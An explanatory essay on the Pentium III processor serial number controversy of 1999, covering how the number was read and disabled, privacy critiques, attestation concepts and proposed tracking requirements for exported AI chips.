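# The Pentium III serial number, trusted computing and the prospect of mandatory AI chip identities

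## Chip identities and the terms needed to discuss them

A chip identity is a number or a cryptographic key that a manufacturer puts into a processor, or into a component beside it, so that people or programs elsewhere can tell the device from all others. Companies use chip identities to keep inventories and to decide which laptops may join their networks. Privacy groups have objected to them since the 1990s because if one party can recognise a machine, others usually can too.

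The best-known dispute began in January 1999, when Intel announced that each of its upcoming Pentium III processors would carry a unique number that software could read. Privacy activists started a boycott. On 27 April 2000, McCullagh (2000), in *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip*, quoted an anonymous Intel source who said that the company's next design would have no such number. Intel confirmed this to The Register (2000) a week later. The number stayed in the Pentium III, though according to Nextgov's *Intel* (2000), Intel had agreed to work with computer makers to switch it off before sale.

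Buyers have accepted many chips with identities since 2000, though events up to then suggested they would not. Phones, and the small security keys that people use to log in to websites, commonly hold secret keys that their owners cannot extract. Many PCs contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component with its own key pair. Intel later put a number much like the Pentium III serial number into some of its processors, and few people noticed. In December 2026 the US Congress was close to going further. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that leaders of both chambers had agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act, which was not yet law, would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips (the processors that train and run large AI models) once they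 leave the country.

The Pentium III serial number was far weaker than later keys, but in some respects more intrusive. Explaining how it could be both requires a few terms.

### A number read aloud and a signed challenge

An identifier is a value that names a device. Authentication proves that a message comes from a particular device, or at least from a member of a known group, which an identifier alone cannot do. The Pentium III had an identifier, its serial number, but no means of authentication.

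The security specialist Bruce Schneier explained the gap within days of Intel's announcement, in *Intel's Processor ID* (Schneier, 1999). He imagined a country in which everyone has an identity card with a unique number, but shopkeepers aren't allowed to look at the card and must accept whatever number the customer reads out. Even if the numbers are unique and permanent, the check is worthless, because anyone who has heard a number can repeat it. A website that requested a Pentium III's serial number was in the shopkeeper's position, because the reply came from software on the visitor's machine that could send any number.

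Now suppose that the shopkeeper generates a new, long random number each time, and the customer has to return it signed with a secret that only the customer holds. Someone who recorded yesterday's signature can't reuse it, because today's number is different. Cryptographers call the random number a challenge or nonce, and they call resending an old answer a replay attack. The US standards institute NIST calls the exchange a challenge-response protocol in a *Glossary* for its digital identity guidelines.

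The signature depends on a pair of related keys. The customer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign. Anyone can have the public key and use it to check the signature, but in practice nobody can sign with the public key alone.

An example with small numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose that in the signature scheme RSA the customer's private key is 7, the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the challenge is 4. The customer raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16. The shopkeeper raises 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original challenge. With numbers this small, the private key is easy to work out from the public one. Real RSA keys commonly have more than 600 digits, to make that calculation infeasible.

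The shopkeeper cannot tell from a public key alone whose key it is. A certificate is a document in which an authority states that a given public key belongs to a given holder, and the authority signs it with its own private key. For a chip, the authority is usually the manufacturer, which certifies that the key belongs to a genuine part it made. Anyone who relies on the certificate therefore relies on the manufacturer and the security of its factory, because a thief who copied the chips' private keys there could impersonate every chip that held them.

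A valid signature proves only that whoever answered had the use of the private key. It does not show who is using the machine or which country it is in, and it stops proving anything about the chip once somebody copies the key out. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, written by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, notes that in many cases a device's owner must be unable to modify or extract its keys, because otherwise the owner could forge its reports. Designers therefore have to treat the owner as a possible attacker. Much of the later argument about who controls a computer starts from that requirement.

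Plain identifiers are still useful when someone can inspect the object that carries them. Schneier's identity card works if the shopkeeper may examine it, and an inspector in a data centre can learn a good deal from the serial numbers on the equipment. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026, which counts periodic on-site audits or inventories among the acceptable security mechanisms. An official who wants to check chips remotely, without sending anyone, needs authentication.

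### Reports about software

A chip identity by itself proves only which chip is present. Remote attestation goes further by giving a distant party a signed report of what software or hardware a machine is running. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a bank that might refuse to do business with a computer unless the bank receives a satisfactory report.

On a PC, the report usually starts with the BIOS, the first software that runs when the machine starts, before the operating system. Whoever controls the BIOS can set conditions for everything that loads afterwards. On Pentium III machines, the BIOS was one of the places where the serial number could be turned off.

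In the layered arrangement that Birkholz and colleagues describe, the BIOS computes a hash of the bootloader, a small program that loads the operating system, before letting it run. A hash is a short fixed-length value that serves as a fingerprint because, in practice, it changes whenever the program does. The bootloader then hashes the operating system's core in the same way. Each program must be unable to alter the record about itself, or a tampered bootloader could report that it was sound. A protected component signs the collected hashes together with a fresh challenge from the other side. A verifier compares the hashes with a list of known values and passes its verdict to the bank, which decides what to do.

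The fresh challenge only partly guards against an old report. It proves that the machine signed after the challenge arrived, but the fingerprints themselves may date from when the machine started, hours or weeks earlier, and an attacker may have broken in since. A match means only that the software is on someone's list. The software may still be unsafe or fail to serve its owner. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge this in passing when they write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'".

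The word "attestation" has a second, much looser meaning in the debate over AI chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Chip Security Act would accept facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip. A company attestation is a firm's declaration of where its chips are. It involves no cryptography, and its reliability depends on the firm's honesty and the penalty for lying.

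### Linkability

Linkability is the ability to tell that two separate interactions came from the same device, even without knowing the user's name. Suppose that the websites of a bookshop and a clinic both read the serial number of a visitor's processor. The clinic may not know who the visitor is, but if the visitor gave a name when paying for a book, anyone who can compare the two sites' records can attach that name to the visit to the clinic's site. The IETF's *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* uses "correlation" for combining information about a person in this way.

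Better cryptography does not by itself prevent tracking, because a public key that never changes identifies a machine just as well as a serial number does. The key is arguably a better identifier, since a user can mislead a tracker by sending a false serial number, but a false signature will fail the check.

Authentication does not require linkability, however. In direct anonymous attestation (DAA), a machine proves that it is one of a large set of genuine devices without revealing which one, so the verifier cannot tell whether two proofs came from the same machine. A signature under one fixed key also authenticates a device but makes it linkable, while the Pentium III number made a device linkable without authenticating it. A well-designed group proof such as DAA suits a bank that wants to know whether a machine is sound, but it is little help to an export official who needs to know which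 chip has gone missing.

### Four questions in one dispute

People who argued about "the chip ID" were often arguing about different questions: who can read the identity, who can switch it off, who holds the records, and what others can refuse to a machine that does not provide its identity. A reassuring answer to one of these questions may leave the others unanswered.

Who can read a chip's identity is the easiest question to settle by design. While the Pentium III feature was on, any program could read the serial number and pass it to anyone. Engineers can instead let only the operating system, a technician with physical access or a trusted verifier read the identity. These limits make it much harder to track a machine across unrelated websites, though anyone with access can still recognise it.

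The off switch also raises the questions of who can use it and what the default is. One PC manual of the period, under the heading *Why would I want to turn off my processor serial number?*, told owners that the number was on by default and that installing a control utility from Intel turned it off. Owners who never read the manual had a choice only in theory. If a government wants a chip's identity to help prevent smuggling, letting the owner turn it off would defeat the purpose, because smugglers would have the most reason to do so.

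Most of the benefits and dangers of chip identities come from keeping records of them. Schneier could think of only one good use for processor numbers, a database of stolen chips that buyers could check before paying, and Intel had said that it would not track stolen processors. A serial number helps catch thieves only if somebody maintains such a list, and whoever keeps it may share or lose the information. Who keeps the records matters especially when chips cross borders. Faisal reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every chip that leaves the United States to be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Foreign buyers will notice that "we" means the United States. Nvidia, which designs many of the most advanced AI chips, has announced that it will require cloud companies outside the United States to adopt software that can track processors for US government audits, Faisal also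 reports.

The right to switch off a chip's identity is worth little if banks, film services and employers all refuse to serve machines whose identity is off. Refusal can be reasonable. A hospital, for example, has good cause not to send patient records to a computer that might be compromised. The disagreement is over who may set such conditions and whether people who fail to meet them have an alternative. Technical improvements do not solve this problem and can make it worse. Replacing a number that anyone can fake with a signature that nobody can forge gives services a much better reason to require the identity.

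### Timeline, 1999 to 2026

*Trusted Computing* (Hinde, 2004), a thesis on the industry's plans and their critics, gives the dates for the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance and for Microsoft. Newsroom America and Rehman date the bill's earlier steps in Congress. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays Politico's report of the latest step.

- January 1999: Intel announces a unique serial number for each Pentium III.
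- October 1999: Microsoft, Compaq, IBM, Intel and Hewlett-Packard found the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA).
- November 1999: An advisory panel of the European Parliament asks members to consider legal measures against the numbered chips.
- May 2000: Intel confirms that its next processor will have no serial number.
- July 2001: The TCPA publishes its first specification.
- July 2002: *Newsweek* introduces the public to Palladium, a Microsoft security project.
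- 2003: The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), successor to the TCPA, answers critics of trusted computing.
- May 2025: Members of Congress introduce the Chip Security Act.
- March 2026: The House Foreign Affairs Committee passes a revised version of the act.
- December 2026: Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backs adding chip export measures to the annual defence bill.

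## How the Pentium III serial number was read and switched off

The Pentium III's processor serial number (PSN) was 96 bits long, and a program could read all of it with a few instructions. In March 1999 Intel published AP-909, a short application note that explained to programmers how to read the number and how to turn it off (Intel, 1999). In the note, Intel promised slightly less about the off switch than its spokesmen had told the press, and the difference later mattered.

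### Reading the number

Software read the serial number with CPUID, an instruction that reports what kind of processor a program is running on. Intel introduced it in the 486 generation, mainly so that programmers could check which features a chip had. Any application can execute it without the operating system's permission.

A processor keeps the values it is working on in small stores called registers, and the main ones on the Pentium III hold 32 bits each. Before running CPUID, a program puts a value in the EAX register to select which information to request. CPUID returns that information in EAX and three other registers.

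CPUID returns the processor signature when EAX contains 1. The signature gives the chip's type, family, model and stepping (Intel's word for a design revision), and it is also the top 32 bits of the serial number. The same call fills the register EDX with feature flags, bits that each show whether the chip has a particular feature. Flag 18 is 1 if the chip has a serial number and the number is switched on. The program saves the signature, which the next call will overwrite, then puts 3 in EAX and runs CPUID again. This second call returns the middle 32 bits of the serial number in EDX and the lowest 32 in the register ECX.

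On an invented chip, the first call returns 00000672. Intel writes these values in hexadecimal, which has sixteen digits (0 to 9, then A to F), each standing for four bits. The 6 is the family, the 7 is the model, and the 2 is the stepping. AP-909 lists family 6, model 7 as the Pentium III. The second call returns 0001B7E4 in EDX and 5A2C90FD in ECX. Intel asked programmers to display the three values together as six groups of four digits, with capital letters, so this chip's serial number is 0000-0672-0001-B7E4-5A2C-90FD.

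Every chip of that model and stepping has the same first two groups, so only the other four distinguish one such chip from another. Those four groups allow about 18 billion billion values, far more than Intel could ever need.

Even so, Intel warned programmers in AP-909 not to assume that the number was unique. A processor running outside its recommended specification, for instance because its owner had set it to run too fast, might misread its serial number and report a wrong one, or one that another chip also reported. Intel advised programmers to combine the serial number with another, independent number so that the pair would probably be unique, and suggested that computer makers add their own safeguards.

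Intel (1999) gave ordinary buyers a simpler account in the read-me file for its Windows control utility, telling them that the number "is designed to be unique". This is consistent with the warning, since a chip may hold a unique number and still report it wrongly. But a shop that tied customers' accounts to their serial numbers without knowing about the warning might lock out a customer whose processor reported the wrong number.

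### A switch that worked in one direction

Software turns off the Pentium III's serial number by setting bit 21 of the model-specific register at address 119h (hexadecimal) to 1. Model-specific registers hold settings for a particular processor design. Intel's sample code reads the register, changes that bit and writes the result back.

The instructions that read and write these registers work only for the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, and for drivers with the same privileges. Hiding the serial number therefore required special access, although any program could read it.

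Once bit 21 is 1, flag 18 reads zero and the highest value that CPUID accepts drops below 3, so programs can no longer read the lower 64 bits of the serial number. They can still read the signature, as they could on earlier processors. A program that finds family 6, model 7 and a zero in flag 18 can therefore tell that somebody has switched the number off, and owners couldn't hide this.

Intel made bit 21 write-once, so after software sets it to 1, it stays at 1 until the processor resets. If software could change it back to 0, a hostile program with kernel access could switch the serial number on, read it and switch it off again without the owner noticing. According to Computerworld New Zealand, Intel argued that requiring a reboot made it harder for an attacker to turn the number on without the user's knowledge.

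This protection had drawbacks for anyone who wanted to use the number only sometimes. Intel promoted the number partly as an extra check in online transactions. A customer who normally kept it off, but whose bank asked for it, had to change the setting, restart the PC, deal with the bank and then switch the number off again. Until that last step, every other program on the machine could read it too.

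According to Intel's read-me file, the utility let users control "which software programs or websites have permission to read" the number. The hardware could not make that distinction, because bit 21 hid the number from all programs or from none. People who often needed the number had good reason to leave it on permanently, which was what worried privacy groups.

### The Windows utility and the BIOS setting

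Few owners would write to a processor register themselves, so Intel provided two controls that did it for them. One was the utility, which ran on Windows 95, 98 and NT each time the machine started. It put an icon in the corner of the screen, which showed a white cross on a red circle when the number was off. According to Intel's published answers to common questions, quoted in *Intel Pentium III* (Shimpi, 1999), the utility sat in the Windows Start-up folder and restored the user's last choice whenever it ran. The other control was a BIOS setting, which could set bit 21 before Windows loaded.

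Brian Gladman, technology adviser to the campaign group Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties (UK), examined both controls in February 1999, after the group had met Intel's representatives. Two Intel employees answered his technical questions. In Gladman's *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature* (1999) the main finding concerns the order of events when a PC starts:

1. The processor resets. Bit 21 is 0, so software can read the serial number.
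2. The BIOS runs. If it has a setting for the serial number and the owner has chosen "off", it sets bit 21 and the number disappears. Otherwise it leaves the bit alone.
3. Windows loads, along with any components that installed programs have asked it to run at start-up.
4. Intel's utility runs and, if the owner wants the number off, sets bit 21.

On a PC that relied on the utility, the number was therefore readable throughout the third step, whatever setting the owner had chosen. Windows could read it, and so could any program that was set to start early enough. Such a program had to wait for a restart after it was installed, but installing software in those years often involved one anyway.

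The serial number never changed, so a program that had read it once and stored it could keep using it even if the owner kept the feature off afterwards. Unlike a leaked password, the number could be changed only by replacing the processor.

The BIOS setting closed this gap, but Intel advised PC makers to leave the number on in the BIOS. Under pressure from critics, it had decided to supply the utility with the number off by default. According to Computerworld New Zealand, Intel treated the two differently because changing a BIOS setting took more technical skill than using the utility, and it did not want customers who wished to use the number to have to attempt it. Customers who wished to hide the number faced the same difficulty, and Gladman expected that most owners would never change the setting. Some owners would not have the setting at all, since Intel could only recommend that manufacturers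 include it and not all of them had agreed.

| | Windows utility | BIOS setting |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Late in the start-up of Windows | Before Windows loads |
| Number's default state, on Intel's advice | Off | On |
| Who has it | Anyone who downloads it or gets it with the PC | Owners whose PC maker includes it |
| Whom it would probably deter, according to Gladman | Ethical software suppliers | All software suppliers |
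| Whom it would probably not deter, according to Gladman | Unethical suppliers, hackers, virus writers, police and intelligence agencies | Hackers, virus writers, police and intelligence agencies |

Gladman thought the BIOS control was much stronger because a supplier would have to tamper with the BIOS or its stored settings to defeat it. That could easily stop the PC working, a risk few companies would take for a serial number. He also thought that reading the number against an owner's wishes would almost certainly be a crime in Britain under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, whichever control the owner used. But he acknowledged that those most likely to try were the people least likely to respect the law, or agencies often exempt from it. He asked PC makers to include the BIOS setting and to ship their machines with the number off.

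### The deep-sleep method

Days before the Pentium III went on sale, the German computer magazine c't announced that its processor expert, Andreas Stiller, had found a way to turn the number back on with software. Computerworld New Zealand reported that the method used "deep sleep", one of the chip's power-saving modes. Leaving that mode can involve a hard reset, which returns bit 21 to 0.

Intel's spokesmen had told the public that only a reboot could turn the number back on. AP-909 said it would stay off "until the processor is reset". Most users would take these to mean the same thing, but a processor can reset as it wakes from sleep while the user's session continues. Stiller had found a case in which Intel's public statement was wrong, although AP-909 was correct.

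Tom Waldrop, an Intel spokesman, acknowledged that deep sleep could allow the number to come back on. He said the utility checked the number's state every 15 seconds and turned it off again if the user wanted it off.

This was a weak defence. In *P-III serial number security in Linux*, posted to the Linux kernel mailing list, the programmer Vojtech Pavlik (1999) pointed out that a driver that could switch the number on could also read it, save it and switch it off again before the next check. The last step was easy because Intel let software turn the number off at any time, and the utility would then find the number off, as it had left it. The first Pentium IIIs ran at 500 MHz, which comes to 7.5 billion clock cycles in 15 seconds, and reading the number with CPUID takes very few of them.

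Contributors to the mailing list disagreed about how much access the attack required. Cazabon understood that c't had managed it from an ordinary program, but Pavlik replied that it needed kernel privileges. That requirement was an obstacle on Linux, where ordinary programs do not have those privileges, but hardly one on Windows 95 and 98, where any program could load a driver that had them.

They also disagreed about whether c't had carried out the attack or only worked out that it was possible. Intel officials told Computerworld New Zealand that someone at c't had called the method sound in theory but not yet demonstrated. "I don't think they've actually done it," said Waldrop. Pavlik, writing in early March, treated the attack as proven.

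In December a third contributor, Thomassen (1999), in *Re: disabling Intel PSN*, recalled reading in a recent issue that c't had since written a fairly simple program to turn the number back on after the machine woke. The magazine was keeping the source code private but would give it to an institution that wanted to act against the feature, perhaps a committee of the European Parliament. Thomassen was writing from memory, and outsiders could not test the program without the code. But Waldrop had already accepted that a reset could bring the number back, so the weakness did not depend on the program.

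A BIOS that set bit 21 only when the machine was switched on would have had the same weakness as the utility. Intel seems to have known about the general problem, because Gladman mentions that the company advised PC makers on how to keep the BIOS control effective while a PC was in use.

### The Zero-Knowledge Systems demonstration

The second test was public. On 10 March 1999, Zero-Knowledge Systems (1999), a Montreal company that sold internet privacy software, announced that Pentium III owners could visit a page on its website to see whether their machines would reveal the number.

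The company's programmer Mario Contestabile had written the test in ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that lets a web page deliver a program with the same powers as installed software. Java applets of the time were more restricted and could not execute CPUID. Contestabile's program read the serial number and stored it in a cookie, a small file that a browser keeps and can later send back to a website. It worked even when Intel's icon showed that the number was off.

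Zero-Knowledge Systems promised to publish the source code but did not explain in its announcement how the program bypassed the utility. The program may have used the interval that Gladman had described a month earlier. A program that arrives through a web page can set itself to run at the next start-up and read the number before the utility hides it.

The demonstration showed that the number could leak on a working PC while Intel's own software indicated to the owner that it was safe, a point c't had left open. It did not show that any website could read the number from any visitor unnoticed. The visitor's browser first had to accept a program, and Intel had stressed in its read-me file that almost all browsers warned users before they downloaded one. It is debatable how reassuring this is, because someone who agrees to install a game or a video player may not know that it will also collect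 a serial number, and a general warning about downloads would not reveal this.

Intel treated the program as an attack. According to John Markoff's article in The New York Times on 29 April, which Geiger (1999) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list, an Intel executive telephoned Symantec, the maker of Norton Antivirus, and called the demonstration "hostile code". Symantec agreed that the program met its own definition of a Trojan horse, a type of malware, and added it to the list that Norton checks. Norton users who visited the Zero-Knowledge page were then warned that they were about to download a virus.

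Symantec's classification was defensible, since the program took a number the user had chosen to hide. But the warning protected only Norton's customers and did not fix the utility.

On Cypherpunks, a mailing list about cryptography and privacy, Hahn (1999) argued that Microsoft was to blame for the security problem. Greg Broiles replied that this would be right if Intel had not claimed that software could deal with the privacy concerns. Broiles had the better argument, because Intel had chosen to answer its critics with a Windows program when the weaknesses of Windows were already well known. Hahn did have a point, though, because an ActiveX program that could collect the serial number could do many worse things to a PC.

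### Serial numbers in earlier chips

During this argument, customers learned that an earlier Intel chip also had a serial number. Pierre Chassaing, a reader of The Register, had found the numbers in Pentium II laptop processors code-named Dixon. Intel called this an erratum, its term for a defect. The Register's *Intel stealth-shipping Coppermine in Dixon guise?* (1999) reported that Chassaing instead suspected Intel of quietly selling Coppermine, a chip planned for release later that year, because both Dixon and Coppermine had their level 2 cache, a type of fast memory, on the processor itself.

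Intel spokesman George Alfs said in Oldfield's *Network* (1999), a column in The Independent, that the company had included the circuit to test its manufacturing process. He said the factory should have switched it off before the chips shipped, but some had "slipped through".

In The Register's *Unique serial number exists in all 25 micron Intel chips*, an anonymous Intel chip designer then claimed that every Intel processor made with 0.25-micron technology, except one older Pentium design, had a serial number, including all Celerons and all current Xeons. Intel replied that a prototype of the circuit was present in some Pentium II and Celeron parts, "purely for validation and testing purposes", and that the factory had disabled it. The company would not say what share of the chips had it.

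The two accounts agree that Intel had sold processors with the circuit before it announced the feature, but they differ over how many, and neither gives figures. A number that no software can read can't be used for tracking, so the factory step that disabled it matters most, and that step had failed on some laptop chips. The step also suggests that Intel could disable the number before a chip left the factory, whereas Pentium III buyers got only switches that had to be set again after every reset.

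The circuit's presence in earlier chips fits a report about why Intel developed it. The Register's *Intel the Chipzilla just naive about PSN*, an opinion piece that drew on an anonymous source inside Intel, suggested that the number began as a defence against re-marking. In this fraud, a dealer relabels a slow processor as a faster, more expensive one and sets it to run at the higher speed. On this account, somebody at Intel later decided to leave the number on and advertise it as a benefit.

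The fraud was real. In April 1998, c't's *Software Exposes Forged Pentium II* (1998) warned German buyers about 266 MHz Pentium IIs on sale as 300 MHz parts, a relabelling that could add about $160 to each chip's value. Stiller, who later found the deep-sleep method, complained that only Intel could stop the forgers and called for "effective technical measures".

A serial number could have been such a measure. Shimpi expected it to reveal a chip's rated speed and week of manufacture. But AP-909 describes no way to work out either from the 64 bits, so a suspicious buyer would probably have had to ask Intel to look the number up. Gladman thought the number could help expose these frauds, but noted that Intel did not appear to be pursuing the idea.

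It would also have had a weakness, because a re-marked chip runs faster than its specification allows, and Intel had warned that a processor might misread its number under those conditions. The claim about the number's origin rests on one unnamed source in an opinion column. It is plausible, but the manufacturing tests that Alfs described would explain the earlier circuits just as well.

### The Linux code

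Linux developers made the kernel itself switch the number off instead of relying on a separate utility. By December 1999, recent development versions of Linux displayed the message "Pentium-III serial number disabled" as they started, and the stable version was due to follow, according to Samuelson's (1999) reply to a question on the kernel mailing list.

The kernel sets bit 21 before it starts any ordinary program, so installed software doesn't get the interval it had on Windows. The remaining exception, according to Pavlik, was that drivers and specially privileged programs from outside suppliers could still turn the number back on if the owner installed them. Owners could not inspect the code of these programs and drivers when the supplier withheld it.

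Linux still includes code that switches the serial number off, as shown in a patch by Darwish (2025), part of a series revising how the kernel handles CPUID. If the processor has a serial number and it is on, the kernel reads the register, sets bit 21 to 1 and writes the result back, as Intel's sample code did in 1999. An owner who wants to keep the number on can add "serialnumber" to the kernel's start-up options. The code also covers processors from Transmeta, which also offered the feature.

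Darwish needed to change the code because switching the number off can lower the highest value that CPUID accepts, a side effect Intel had described in AP-909. The revised kernel stores a copy of what CPUID reports, which would be out of date after the switch, so the patch makes the kernel read everything again.

Darwish's patch also proposed renaming the function that disables the serial number from `squash_the_stupid_serial_number()` to `disable_cpu_serial_number()`, and adding a comment to explain that the reason was privacy. In the version that Darwish (2026) and the kernel maintainer Borislav Petkov both signed, Petkov noted the removal of some "unrelated changes", and the function has its old name.

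## What the serial number could prove and what it revealed

Patrick Gelsinger, an Intel vice-president, introduced the serial number on 20 January 1999 in a speech at the RSA Data Security Conference. Gelsinger said Intel had until then pictured "a world of a billion connected computers". It now wanted "a billion trusted computers", and the serial number was the first step towards them. *Hardware-Based ID, Rights Management, and Trusted Systems* (Weinberg, 2000) quotes the speech and works out what might follow if Intel succeeded.

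### What Intel wanted the number for

Asset tracking was the least ambitious proposed use. A company with thousands of PCs could record each machine's location, configuration and software under its serial number, then recognise the machine over the network. Companies already did this with a number stored on the hard disk or with the network card's address, so the processor's number added little, though it would stay the same if the disk was replaced. In AP-909, Intel also suggested related uses, such as telling users apart when they contacted a help desk.

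Intel also promoted the number as an extra check in online shopping. A customer could tell a shop to accept orders on an account only from certain processors, and add another after buying a new PC. A thief who had the customer's password would also need the serial number.

Gelsinger described a protected chat room that would exclude anyone unable to "deliver the processor serial number". He also spoke of delivering films and music securely, and promised stronger access controls in 2000 and checks on the PC's integrity in 2001. Weinberg imagines the finished system, in which a film company's server requests a PC's serial number, checks for a payment linked to that machine, and sends the film in a form that plays a set number of times and that the customer cannot copy.

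Intel's actual work with publishers was much more modest. According to Weinberg, Intel helped them develop websites that admitted visitors based on the serial number, but the sites used the number only to check whether the visitor had a Pentium III. The aim was to sell the processor by offering pages that other PCs could not show. The sites could also have identified a Pentium III from its processor signature, which nobody could hide.

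Who would gain from sending a false serial number depends on how the number is used. An office taking inventory of its own PCs has little reason to falsify it. A customer who has locked an account to one PC wants the check to work, and the person likely to send a false number is a thief at another PC. When a film company rents out a film, the customer is the one likely to cheat, and he owns the machine and has time to tamper with it.

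### Schneier's argument and Intel's answer

Schneier compared the number to an identity card that no shopkeeper may examine. Without the comparison, the argument runs as follows:

1. A website cannot read a visitor's processor directly. It depends on software on the visitor's machine to read the number and send it.
2. Whoever controls that machine can change the software. A patch to the operating system, for example, could catch a request for the number and return a false one.
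3. The website cannot tell a false number from a true one, because any 96 bits in the right format look as good as any others.

A website's operator therefore learns only what number somebody chose to send. Schneier concluded that a cryptographer could not use the number to build a secure system for identification, copy protection or online commerce.

To address the second premise, Intel recommended that a shop send the customer an applet, a small program that arrives with a web page, to execute the CPUID instruction. Since CPUID doesn't need the operating system's help, a patched system function could not falsify the result. The applet would also stay on the machine only while it ran, which left an attacker little time to interfere with it.

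But an attacker does not have to work in that time, because he can visit the shop once, save the applet and study it for a week. He can then change a few bytes so that it sends a victim's number instead of the one CPUID returned, or write his own program that sends the shop the same kind of message. Encrypting the message would not stop him, because the applet would have to contain the key. He could also run the shop's or publisher's software on a simulated computer whose CPUID instruction returns any number he likes, as Kim Schmitz, the head of a German security firm, suggested in Tom's Hardware's *Is Intel's New CPU Identification for Data Security Only a Marketing Gag?*

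A shop could send a different applet on every visit, forcing the attacker to start again each time. That would deter some people, and Intel's method was better than calling an ordinary system function. It made lying harder, but the applet still ran on a machine that the shop did not control, so Schneier's second premise still holds.

The method also burdened honest customers. The software that ran Java applets could not execute CPUID, so the shop's program needed broader permissions, and the browser would ask the customer whether to trust it. Customers who agreed had to trust the shop with much more than a serial number. If they refused, they might also lose the use of other programs on the site that relied on the Pentium III's new multimedia instructions.

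Schneier's conclusion is too strong for the locked shopping account, where the serial number was in effect a second password. It would stop a thief who had guessed the victim's password but knew nothing else about them. He could send any serial number he liked, but he would not know which one to send.

The serial number made a poor password, though, because the customer could not change it and gave the same one to every shop that asked. Tom's Hardware's *Latest News from AMD and Intel* asked how hard it would be for hackers to collect numbers from users and present them to shops. It would not have been very hard, since a hostile program that recorded passwords on a victim's PC could also read the serial number. Gladman expected no large gain in security until PCs and their software became safer.

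Bradner (1999), in *Identify the user not the processor*, a column for the trade paper Network World, also pointed out that a shop needs to know who is buying, while the serial number only identifies a chip. Families share PCs, and people sell them. Bradner would have preferred Intel to develop a cheap smart card and reader. Customers could plug in a card when they wanted to identify themselves and take it out afterwards. They could also buy packs of cards anonymously and use a different one with each shop.

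### How one number joins separate records

A program had to read the Pentium III's serial number and send it, because the chip itself transmitted nothing. Some early reports suggested otherwise. Brand (1999), in *Intel Chip ID and Privacy*, told readers of a Connecticut newspaper that the chip broadcast its number when the computer was turned on. The serious privacy objection concerned what would happen once many companies had programs that read and sent the number.

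Weinberg calls the serial number a common identifier, one that unrelated organisations can all use for the same person or machine. In his view, the greatest obstacle to combining files about people was that each company kept them in its own format and under its own identifiers. Barry Steinhardt of the American Civil Liberties Union raised a similar worry in *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside*, comparing the number to the Social Security number, which many American organisations use to identify people.

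Suppose three companies read the serial number of the same PC. The table shows what each has on file, using invented names and details. It leaves out the first two groups of the serial number, which are the same on many chips.

| Company | Its own label for the visitor | Serial number | What it has recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software shop | Customer 4417 | 0001-B7E4-5A2C-90FD | Ruth Adler, with her home address |
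| Epilepsy forum | "heron22" | 0001-B7E4-5A2C-90FD | Asked whether employers can find out about seizures |
| Recruitment site | Cookie 8F31 | 0001-B7E4-5A2C-90FD | Searched for jobs as a delivery driver |

Without the serial numbers, nothing in the three records matches. The forum recorded a nickname, and the recruitment site recorded only a cookie it had set. A browser returns a cookie only to the site that set it, so the shop and the forum would have given the same visitor different cookies.

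Anyone who obtains all three files can match the records by serial number and learn that Ruth Adler, at a known address, seems to have seizures and is looking for work as a driver. Neither the forum nor the recruitment site asked for her name, but the shop did, and one named record is enough to identify all the others. Gladman described a more serious case of the same danger, in which people in repressive countries write about politics under a pseudonym, often from the PC they use for everything else.

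The combined file may also be wrong. If Ruth's son wrote the forum post on the family PC, the file still lists the seizures as hers, and she may never learn why recruiters don't call her.

Companies in 1999 could already combine records by matching names and addresses when customers had supplied them, and Weinberg notes that some had begun to synchronise their cookies across sites. The serial number added an easy way to match the records of people who had given no name, and it would have remained after they deleted their cookies.

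DoubleClick, an online advertising company, showed how much demand there was for such files. It merged with Abacus and planned to match Abacus's database of people's real names and detailed buying habits with its own records of web surfing. DoubleClick backed off only after government investigations, private lawsuits and a consumer boycott. Weinberg argues that, with a common identifier, companies could make such matches "without public relations headaches".

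Weinberg worried most about the monitoring of what people read, watch and listen to. A reader who pays cash for a book leaves no record of having read it, but a publisher that sold only to machines with serial numbers could keep a list of every work each customer opened. It could also look up a customer's other records before setting a price, and charge more to those who seemed willing to pay it.

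None of this required the number to reveal a name. Weinberg contrasts the serial number with an idea for taxing online sales that Ira Magaziner, an adviser to President Clinton, floated in 1998. Shoppers would carry an electronic card that stated their country of residence and nothing else. Weinberg thought the scheme unworkable, but the card would have given merchants the fact they needed. A merchant with a serial number would have to look up everything on file about the machine to find the shopper's country of residence.

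Shimpi quotes Intel's promise that it would not track which numbers went to which consumers, "nor will Intel entertain any offers to develop such a list". The promise was useful, but it did not answer the objection, because the shop in the example needed nothing from Intel. It learned Ruth Adler's name from her and the number from her PC.

### Why "off by default" might not last

The control utility left the number off by default, and no company could collect it if owners kept it off. Weinberg doubted that this would be enough, because websites could require the number for entry, and word processors, browsers or even the operating system could be designed not to run without it. A few companies dominated the markets for operating systems and major applications, so a customer who objected might have no alternative. According to the Dutch trade paper Computable, the privacy groups behind the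 boycott feared the same pressure from software makers and online shops.

Weinberg expected that a typical customer would turn the serial number on once, for a popular service that required it, and leave it on. Every other program and website able to read the number could then use it too.

RealNetworks, which made popular software for playing music and video, had set a precedent of sorts. It had given each copy of its player a unique identifier, which the player sent out when the user played material from the internet. After bad publicity in 1999, the company announced a version that would not send the identifier unless the user chose to allow it. Weinberg reports that the company also said some content providers might require customers to turn the identifier on.

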